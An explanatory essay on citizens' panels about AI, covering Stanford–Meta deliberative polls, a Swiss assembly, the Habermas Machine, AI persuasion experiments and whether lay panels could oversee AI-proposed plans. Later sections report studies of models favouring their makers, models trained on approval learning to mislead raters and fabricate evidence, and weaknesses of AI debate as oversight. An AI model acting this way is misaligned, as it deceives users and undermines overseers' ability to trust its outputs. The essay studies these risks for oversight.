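Some opinions changed considerably in two days. The share of Americans who opposed the secret use of past conversations rose from 36 to 52 percent. In Spain, support for humanlike chatbots in general rose from 38 to 54 percent, though it hardly changed in Brazil and fell slightly in Germany. The share of Spaniards who wanted a chatbot to say in every reply that it was a bot dropped from 22 to 6 percent, and many came to prefer occasional reminders.

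The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. A rule that allows any legal use also allows romance, and it doesn't require that users know what they are dealing with. Yet it was more popular in every country than the rule that mentioned romance and required informed users. In Brazil, at least 42 percent of participants must have supported both letting users interact in any legal way and limiting chatbots to friendly companionship. Some may have meant that users should be free to ask for romance and chatbots should decline. More likely, many people reacted to the word "romantic", and a weekend of discussion did not remove this effect.

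Participants also learned less than the organisers might have hoped. The briefing materials answered all five questions in a quiz, and scores rose on most of them, especially the one about what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (make things up). But even after the weekend, in every country fewer than half the participants could pick the correct description of how chatbots work. People may not need to know this to decide whether a chatbot should keep their conversations, but they would need it much more to judge what AI might become.

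Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative. They weighted the results to match each country's population by age, sex and education, but weighting by these traits can't correct for a greater interest in AI among those who took part. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high for October 2023.

### From chatbots to agents

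The next round, in October 2024, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. It involved 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, summarises participants' views on 19 proposals. They wanted agents to ask before remembering their preferences, and to ask again later. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without telling the user what they were doing.

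In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the user had to approve each action before it became final. Their caution is not necessarily a change from 2019, when most jurors would have let an unexplained system diagnose strokes. The organisers had told those jurors that the system was better than human experts, and people may not believe that of an agent.

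This seems to be the latest round with published results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced another for 2026 with more companies, but *Understanding AI Adoption*, its page for a July 2026 symposium, lists no industry forum after 2025.

### What the companies did with the results

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the first of these polls with influencing the company's notices to users, its approach to chatbot memory and its choice of a more neutral default style. Meta says an earlier forum, on harassment in virtual reality, contributed directly to a feature that detects speech and helps users mute it. But its account of the 2023 poll gives no example of a product that the company gave up, and doesn't mention the limit on romantic chatbots that more than 70 percent of participants in every country supported.

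Companies also tend to describe the results as support for their existing plans. Cohere's chief AI officer said the 2025 discussions "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", then mentions that "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon. The participants had discussed whether an agent should remember their preferences. People can welcome an agent that does so without wanting a superintelligent assistant, just as people in Britain accepted a test with a balloon and a water pipe but not putting particles in the stratosphere.

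### The Swiss assembly of November 2025

Forty people from French-speaking Switzerland had a more open task. Over two weekends, they decided which questions about AI mattered most and wrote 20 proposals. The AI centre of EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such panels, designed and ran it.

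EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 734 filled in a survey. Of these, 177 volunteered to give up four days, and the organisers chose the 40 members from this group by a weighted lottery. The volunteers were more educated and slightly less right-wing than the other respondents. The lottery corrected the difference in education, perhaps a little too far. Among survey respondents, 44 percent had a university-level education, compared with 49 percent of volunteers and 38 percent of members.

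The survey recorded what people thought before any organised learning. Thirty-seven percent of respondents were positive about AI's impact on society and 31 percent were negative. Ninety percent wanted AI systems to tell users when they were dealing with a machine, and 70 percent wanted strict public control of AI development. Fifty-seven percent had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies and under 2 percent for social media companies.

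On the first weekend, members heard from experts and two members of parliament, and identified eight groups of issues. On the second, they reduced these to five and wrote proposals for each:

- **The state:** a federal office for AI, and lasting public funding for AI research.
- **Access and education:** public courses on AI, and more money for sport, theatre and other activities where people meet in person.
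- **Work:** a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help for people who have to change careers.
- **Origin:** a label that proves a human made something, and a right for authors to keep AI from using their work.
- **Responsible use:** an independent body to audit AI systems, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

Some of these proposals would cost AI companies money, so the assembly did not simply approve what the industry wanted. The proposal on research funding is more awkward because it names EPFL as a possible recipient, and EPFL's AI centre hosted the assembly and paid for it together with a foundation. Marcel Salathé, the speaker who introduced members to AI, was also a professor at the centre. Members may well have wanted to fund universities anyway, since the survey respondents trusted universities most. Testing whether they would have proposed this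 without EPFL's involvement would require a second assembly with a different host.

The members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. This shows that they noticed no pressure, but they could not know what another speaker would have told them.

In a final questionnaire, 39 members reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before. In the Stanford poll of 2023, the share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 points in each of the four countries. By contrast, learning made the recruited groups in GM Nation? more worried about risks, and the American panels on human enhancement more opposed to several uses. This difference may be because people can try a chatbot at home and find it useful, which they couldn't do with a GM crop or a brain implant. More of the Stanford participants had used a chatbot by the end of the poll. But an AI company or an AI research centre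 organised each of the AI panels, so a selection of information favourable to AI could also explain the change.

### Products, rules or a transformed society?

These panels mostly judged things that already existed or that someone could introduce within a few years.

| Panel | What it judged | Could it reject AI altogether? |
|---|---|---|
| British juries, 2019 | Three automated systems in four situations | No, every option was automated |
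| Stanford poll, 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | No, only particular behaviours |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Issues that the members chose | Members could have proposed it |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a poll in October 2025 on a Colorado law about algorithms that affect people's jobs, health care and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists consumer rights and companies' legal duties among its topics. Citizens can reasonably judge these near-term rules from what they know of work and housing today.

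The Swiss members came closest to judging a transformed society. In their preamble, they call an "all-AI" world neither desirable nor appealing and ask for limits on AI systems that make decisions by themselves. But the published programme includes no detailed picture of such a world, so it is unclear exactly what they were rejecting. Their proposals are also more modest than the preamble. Before the assembly, 63 percent of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the proposals deals directly with this.

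The most popular condition in the Stanford polls was that users should know what an AI system is doing and be able to stop it. Participants supported some version of this in three rounds across nine countries, which is good evidence that people want it. But this condition works only for choices that each user can make alone. A user can delete a chatbot's memory but can't opt out of a labour market in which AI does most of the work. The Swiss members wanted everyone to stay free to choose whether to use AI, which could prove as difficult as avoiding power mowers on Sclove's suburban street. If employers, banks and neighbours all expect people to use AI, anyone who refuses will be at a disadvantage.

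Organisers have some good reasons not to show panels a detailed long-term future. Nobody knows what it will look like, and every detail can influence the verdict, as the Indian jury's films and the American forum's fictional scenes showed. But if organisers leave the future out, panelists fill the gap with their own guesses and may each be judging a different future.

### Do AI juries only endorse the technology?

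A jury in Brussels considered an imaginary future AI that would decide which households get electricity during a shortage. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), Pop Stefanija and Heyman, two of the researchers behind the jury, criticise their own work. They had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

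The jurors often asked what data the system would use and how it would decide. The researchers could not answer, because nobody had designed it. The jurors instead wrote short stories about a good or bad future with the system, and an image generator illustrated the stories. The jurors then agreed on seven principles, including that the system must favour disadvantaged people and that it must collect as little data as possible.

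These principles conflict in practice. The system can protect people who depend on breathing machines at home only if it collects data about their health. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list resembles the abstract principles that experts usually write, which the jury was supposed to improve on. The list is also weak evidence of what Brussels residents want, because the organisers selected 20 people, 14 came to the first session, and only nine finished.

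The critique also applies to the 2019 juries. One Manchester juror doubted that AI could tell whether someone would reoffend, but had to vote for one of three AI systems. Fifteen jurors chose system A for this task, although it was less accurate than a human expert. Some of them might have preferred to leave the decision to a police officer, but they couldn't vote for that.

These panels sometimes reject what organisers put in front of them. The Stanford participants turned down secret memory and chatbots that pass as human, and the 2019 jurors mostly rejected the most advanced system outside medicine. But the critique shows that a panel can prefer one AI system to another without approving of AI for the task. Organisers could easily tell the two apart by adding a human decision-maker, or no system at all, to the list of options.

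Some people now want citizens to decide much larger questions. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that held events in Geneva in summer 2026, calls for global citizen deliberation to become central to international AI governance. In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore went further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most powerful AI should develop.

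## AI systems as briefers and mediators in citizen deliberation

A worldwide assembly like the one Landemore proposes would produce more questions and comments, in more languages, than human staff could easily handle, and AI systems could take on some of this work. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies. Five jobs matter most to a lay panel, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

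| Job | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining technical material | Rewriting a report in plain language | Tests of the rewriting, not of panels that rely on it |
| Answering questions | A chatbot that panelists consult between sessions | Experiments with individuals, mostly using chatbots told to persuade |
| Moderating | Managing the queue of speakers | Use in online discussions, including Stanford's polls with Meta |
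| Summarising | Condensing hundreds of comments into a page | Tests on real comments, with other people as judges |
| Drafting a common statement | Proposing wording that a divided group can accept | Experiments with groups of about five |

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help people reflect and exchange views but should not reach conclusions for them. These roles are hard to separate, because even simplifying a text can change its meaning. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a project that simplifies official documents for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. One sentence gave life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018–20 as 76.8 years for males. In the simplified version, boys born in those years "were expected to live 77 years". This is much easier to read, but the original figure assumes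 that death rates will never change, so it isn't a forecast for those boys. The difference could mislead a panel on pensions.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested AI mediator (a system that summarises, moderates or drafts common positions for a group) is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works in six steps:

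1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion in the experiments was 65 words long.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process a few times to produce a shortlist.
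5. The participants rank the shortlist themselves, and the system sends the group's favourite back to everyone.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The voting rule has to keep near-duplicate statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five participants favour a trial of votes at 16 and two want no change, but the system has written three similar statements proposing the trial. If only first choices counted and each supporter picked a different statement, "no change" would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Each of the three trial statements beats "no change" by three to two, so one of them wins.

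*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. Participants vote on the shortlist, but if the predictions are wrong, a statement they would have liked may never reach them, and they have no way of finding out.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better.

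The critiques improved the statements. Participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. People may like a statement more simply because they worked on it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some of the revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that ignored them.

Opinions also converged. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent in the first set of experiments. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. But opinions converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

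The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people who matched the British population on traits such as age and ethnicity. The participants met for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts.

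The assembly heard no experts, and the system does not check facts, so if participants are misinformed, it may write a polished statement that repeats their mistakes. Most people in Britain already had a view on prisons and Brexit, but more than half of the panelists at the 2008 nanotechnology forum started with no opinion on the technology's risks and benefits. A mediator that works from people's opinions can do little for such a panel until someone has briefed the panelists.

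### Criticisms and successors

No independent team seems to have published a replication with human groups. Simulated participants would be cheaper, but they agree too easily. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated an experiment on principles of fair distribution with AI agents in place of people. The most popular principle won in 29 of 33 AI groups, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. A mediator tested on such agents would probably seem more effective than it would be with people.

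*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Palomo Hernández adds that designers build in their own idea of good deliberation when they decide what the system should maximise and how it should combine opinions.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think it is fair. This is true, but a system that selects for approval will still tend to favour wording that nobody objects to. The same problem arose without AI in the 2025 British dialogue on solar geoengineering, whose organisers left a proposal off their list of principles because participants disagreed about it.

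Participants in these experiments also never talked to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation, and Niemeyer and colleagues' finding on the value of group-building supports this. A follow-up paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, treats live moderation as a separate task for people or other AI systems. A consensus conference could keep the discussion between people and use the machine on the last night, when tired panelists have to agree on wording.

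*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence and let them avoid the statements they dislike most. *Habermolt* (2026) objects that AI mediators save work for the organiser but not for participants, who still have to read and write, so it gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This would save participants time, but they may learn very little about the issue, in which case the result would not be their considered judgment.

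### Do AI summaries represent minorities?

The Habermas Machine gave minority views at least proportional weight in groups of about five. On average, 29 percent of a group held the minority view. Its first statements gave that view a weight of 29 percent, and its revised statements gave it 36 percent. Even so, the majority view gained supporters more often than the minority view did.

AI summaries do less well with much larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then judged a summary, partly on how well it represented their view. The study used these judgments to train a scoring model, which then rated summaries by 18 language models.

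To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented people less well if they said yes. The gap for tariffs reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap for AI was about 0.02. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07.

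This result came from the scoring model rather than directly from the 4,500 judges, and the model's scores correlated only at about 0.48 with people's own ratings. The study also compared AI systems only with one another. Human authors can be uneven too, as the choice of quotations in the 2010 report on synthetic biology showed. A panel of 15 can at least read a draft and object to it before publication, which is much harder for 1,000 people.

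### Would people take part?

In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of deliberation tasks, such as recruiting participants, summarising and checking facts, and randomly described each task as the work of a human or an AI (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). When AI did the task, people were less willing to join the deliberation, by 0.30 points from an average of about 4. This effect is small, about 15 percent of a standard deviation. They also expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. People particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, where many researchers think it has most to offer, but they didn't mind AI checking facts.

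These respondents were only imagining the process, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew an algorithm wrote the statements and still endorsed them. But people have to accept an invitation before they can try the system. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested for a similar penalty in the United States and Britain when AI contacts people about politics.

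The reluctance came mainly from people who were already sceptical of AI, which is a particular problem for a panel about AI. Suppose half the population is sceptical, and 3 percent of sceptics accept the invitation compared with 4 percent of everyone else. Sceptics then make up 43 percent of the volunteers. If the organiser draws 15 of them at random, sceptics will have a majority 29 percent of the time instead of half the time. Organisers can correct for this by asking volunteers about their attitudes to AI before the draw.

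### How far a chatbot can move opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. A typical conversation moved people's agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model.

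The models persuaded people mainly with information. Telling a model to give facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

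When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. Fact-checking an AI briefing is still worth doing because it removes errors, but it might not reduce the briefing's influence much.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human experts. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can also change behaviour, leading people to sign real petitions.

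### One briefer for the whole panel

A briefing system would normally be instructed to inform people rather than persuade them, so these numbers do not measure how much it would change a panel's views. But the experiments do show that giving people many relevant facts in conversation is an effective way to persuade them, and that is also a briefer's job. A lay panel may be easier to influence than the people in these experiments, since it knows little about the technology and may consult the system for weeks.

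Human-written briefings can slant a panel too, but a consensus conference also hears a dozen or so experts, who tend to lean in different directions. If every panelist relies on one AI system, its slant affects them all in the same way. Suppose a population is evenly split and the system persuades 10 in every 100 people to switch from opposing a technology to supporting it. The chance that a random panel of 15 has a majority in favour rises from 50 to 79 percent. Running more panels would not reveal the problem, because panels with the same briefer would mostly agree. They would pass the fourth test of a considered judgment (similar panels reach similar verdicts) because the same briefing had swayed them all, which means they would fail the fifth (independence from the briefing).

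When a panelist asks a chatbot a question at home, the other panelists don't see the answer, so they can't correct errors in it. At a public hearing, everyone hears an expert's answer and another expert can dispute it. Private conversations could still help if panelists ask different questions and bring what they learn back to the group.

### When the briefer's maker has a stake

Companies that make AI systems have an interest in what panels conclude about AI, and these systems may favour their makers without being instructed to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

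Another of their tests is closer to a briefing. A user with an interesting job had been offered a duller one with better pay, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 mentioned this paper in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. When the offer was Anthropic's, it also described the paper as stronger support for moving. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in just over half of its answers about an Anthropic offer, while other models almost never did.

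Betley and colleagues warn that many of these biases are small, and that their tests can't rank the companies fairly because most of the tests were developed on Claude models. But the test shows how a panel could go wrong. The paper exists and is relevant, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct whether an answer includes it or leaves it out. The company's booklet on roadside cameras, in the first section, raised the same problem.

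Developers can also change how persuasive a system is without outsiders noticing. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently. An organiser who tests a system before the panel meets therefore needs to know that the panel will use the same version.

### Remedies

Consulting models from rival companies should help counter each model's bias toward its own maker, because that bias differs between companies. It helps less with biases the models share. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that language models tend to favour AI itself. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary they predicted by about 10 percent. A panel on AI that consulted three rival chatbots might get the same bias from all three and mistake their agreement for confirmation.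 Rival models are more useful for finding gaps, if the organiser asks each one what the others left out.

Human witnesses can spot omissions that panelists would miss, as the sociologist did for the Danish panel on environmental economics in 2003. But they may struggle in a direct exchange with an AI system. In the 2026 experiments, AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters with extra coaching. Consensus conferences already limit how long experts may speak, so they could apply similar limits to an AI witness. The panel would get less information from it but have more time to question what it heard.

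Organisers can also tell panelists what instructions the system has been given. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot had less influence on people who had first seen its persuasive aim and its exact instructions. The reduction was at least 2 points on each of the study's 60 issues. Teaching people about AI may help too, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). But publishing the instructions would not reveal a bias that comes from training.

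Published transcripts would let outsiders find false claims and leading answers, as the video archive did for the Indian jury. But readers can't detect selective evidence from a single transcript, because they don't see what the system would have told someone else. Betley and colleagues found the bias only by asking the same question many times with different company names. Before a panel meets, its organisers could let supporters and critics of the technology run the same kind of test on the briefing system.

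It is sometimes simpler for an organiser to remove company names from the documents a system summarises. When coding agents had to pick the best of several answers, they favoured those labelled as the work of more capable models. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers, without the labels. Removing names won't work if the system can still recognise the product the panel is judging. In that case, a system whose maker has no stake in the product should write the briefing.

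## Whether the findings carry over to futures proposed by AI

An AI system could write both the plan that a panel judges and the panel's briefing. Some people hope to use very capable AI safely by having AI systems generate plans and people judge whether the outcomes are desirable. Nobody would carry out a plan that people had not approved.

In Eric Drexler's open agency model, people give a goal to several different AI models, which propose a variety of plans. Independent systems criticise the plans and help people choose between them. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a time limit and a budget, while monitors check the results. Drexler relies on keeping these roles separate rather than on keeping each system weak, so a very capable model could fill any of them. He doesn't specify who should choose the plan, but a lay panel is an obvious candidate.

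### The argument from lay panels

The case for using a panel could run as follows:

1. Lay panels have reached considered judgments on technologies that their members had never lived with.
2. People can judge whether an outcome is desirable without being able to design a plan that leads to it.
3. For the people judging it, a future designed by an AI system is one more outcome outside their experience.
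4. The conditions that helped past panels to judge well would also hold for such a plan.
5. So ordinary people could judge such plans.

People can judge many outcomes they could not design. A diner, for example, can tell whether a soup is good without knowing the recipe. But the diner has tasted the soup, whereas a panel has to judge a proposed future from a description and depends on someone else to say whether it can be achieved.

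The argument for applying these findings to futures proposed by AI is weakest on whether the conditions of the earlier panels would still hold. Those panels had human experts who understood the proposal and disagreed about it in public. They usually judged a single technology, and its developers had not tailored it to win that panel's approval. Governments could also proceed in stages and stop if something went wrong.

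### Experts who understand the proposal

The Danish panel of 2003 noticed the problem with the discount rate because a sociologist knew the economists' methods well enough to criticize them. If an AI system designed a plan beyond the level of human experts, there might be no human witness who understood it well enough to criticize it.

Something like this may already be happening in theoretical computer science. *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons for the 2027 rules at STOC, a leading conference in the field. The programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. It worries that some speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers. Each of the last two conferences received about 800 submissions. STOC says its public list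 for 2027 has 1,665, even though the committee now limits each author to five.

The committee doesn't say how many authors fail to understand their papers, and submissions may have risen for other reasons. But these authors work on narrow technical questions, where a computer can often check a proof that nobody understands. No program can check whether a plan would make a region a better place to live, so it would matter more if experts fell behind on such plans.

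Organisers could at least find out how much of the AI's plan their witnesses understand. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to explain the paper's main ideas in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, and reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor. A panel's organisers could ask each witness to explain the plan and take questions from a rival expert, without help from AI. They could then tell the panelists which parts no witness could explain. Otherwise the experts' presence could mislead the panel into thinking that they understand the whole plan. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a person's approval can make an unchecked AI result look as though a human had verified it.

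AI systems could also replace some of the missing experts by arguing against the plan.

### Lay judges of AI debates

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides who is right. It is one method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach a point the judge can check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, a judge could settle questions this way that are far too hard for the judge to solve. But the paper also casts doubt on whether the theory describes real AI, because even a superhuman system probably could not solve the hardest of these problems.

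Researchers have also tested AI debate with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on Covid-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with 507 people and a newer model, on little-known scientific and technical subjects.

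| Percentage of correct answers | Before → after two opposing AI systems | Before → after a single AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63 → 70 | 61 → 60 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41 → 58 | 51 → 49 |

Having an adviser argue the other side helped judges keep the right answer. In the Covid-19 experiment, judges who started out right gave up the right answer about half the time when a single adviser argued against them. After a debate, 12 to 20 percent of the judges who had started out right switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been.

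The accuracy is still low, since random guessing would get half of these questions right. In the newer experiment, the debate group also had more room to improve, because it started 10 points below the single-adviser group. Combining several judges' votes, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. But lay panels depend on discussion, and judges who talked in small groups after a debate did not become more accurate, going from 63 to 62 percent. They had ten minutes at most, so this is weak evidence of what four days of discussion would do.

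Style can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Making one side's case longer, adding jargon or faulty logic to it, or having it stress an early piece of information moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the others 46 percent. This doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence made them more accurate, but facilitators could easily encourage the habit.

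People also struggle to correct an adviser they expect to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI system was usually but not always correct. After researching its answers online, participants became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate test, reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the system was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

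These experiments all used factual questions with known answers, whereas nobody can look up whether a future is desirable. Debaters can also mislead a judge without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge can verify a true claim and still accept an interpretation the debater chose strategically. Questioning the system directly has a similar weakness because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the system's answers influence what people ask next.

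Judging these futures may get harder as AI systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of oversight in four games. Oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking that the critic knows more than the judge, and that the judge uses the criticism to verify something rather than taking it on trust. An AI critic is therefore most useful to a panel when it points to something a person can inspect, such as a flood map or a clause in a contract.

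### One technology or a whole society

Most panels judged a single technology in a society that otherwise stayed much the same. Danes could imagine GM food in their supermarkets because they knew the supermarkets. An AI system's plan might change jobs, housing, transport and taxes at once, and the effect of each change would depend on the others. A plan with only ten measures would contain 45 pairs that could interact.

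Organisers could divide the plan among several panels. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people could check AI in large deliberations by breaking tasks into smaller ones. But this works badly when the parts depend on each other. One panel might accept a distant hospital because of a planned railway, while another rejects the railway as too expensive.

It may be better to show one panel several complete plans, as Drexler's model would allow. Indian smallholders judged three futures for farming in 2001, so lay people can judge plans at this scale, though the best future might again be one that the panel wasn't shown.

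### Proposers that optimise for approval

An AI system could write a thousand plans, predict how a particular panel would react to each, and submit the one it expects the panel to like most. The Habermas Machine already makes such predictions about short statements. Earlier proposers also wanted approval, but Monsanto, for example, had designed its crops for farmers years before anyone chose the 14 panelists in Canberra.

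This can mislead a panel even if the system never tries to deceive anyone. Suppose plans vary in quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the panel's errors in judging them vary by the same amount. The panel will overrate some plans and underrate others, and these errors will average out across all the plans. But the plan it likes best is probably one that it overrates. On average, it would overrate the most appealing of ten plans by about 11 points, and the most appealing of a thousand by about 23. The winning plan would still be better than most, but much worse than the panel thought.

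Training a system on people's approval can do more damage. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions and write programs in ways that people would rate as correct. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 points on the reading task, and the share of wrong programs by 18 points. Without being told to deceive, the models learned to select or invent evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people usually run. A planner trained on panels' votes might similarly learn to propose plans that satisfy panels on the questions they usually ask. The models were small, and the evaluators had only three to ten minutes. A panel with several days might do better.

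*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training a model purely to persuade substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, and that rewarding the model for how it persuades as well as how much can reduce the problem.

Organisers could require the developer to submit the plans before the panel is drawn by lot. The system could then tailor its plans to people in general, but not to the 15 panel members. Developers could also avoid rewarding the system for approval. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes shopping assistants trained on simulated customers' ratings. Satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell, partly because the assistants learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the simulated customers saw the likely result of their purchase before rating the assistant, both satisfaction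 and benefit improved.

A panel could likewise ask a second system to simulate a plan's results without showing it the first system's argument for the plan. This would keep the first system from influencing the forecast, but it wouldn't make the forecast accurate, and thirty years in a region are much harder to simulate than the purchase of the wrong television.

### Time to proceed in stages

Past panels could approve one step without approving the next, as British participants did with the SPICE balloon test. Panels could still do this even if AI became far more capable than people, because it depends mainly on whether governments are willing to wait between steps. The small steps with limited budgets that Drexler describes would help.

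Some plans work only as a whole, however, and some first steps are hard to reverse. Governments may also hurry if they fear that a rival will go first. AI systems could write plans much faster than panels can judge them. A simple remedy might be to limit how many plans a developer may submit, as STOC limits submissions.

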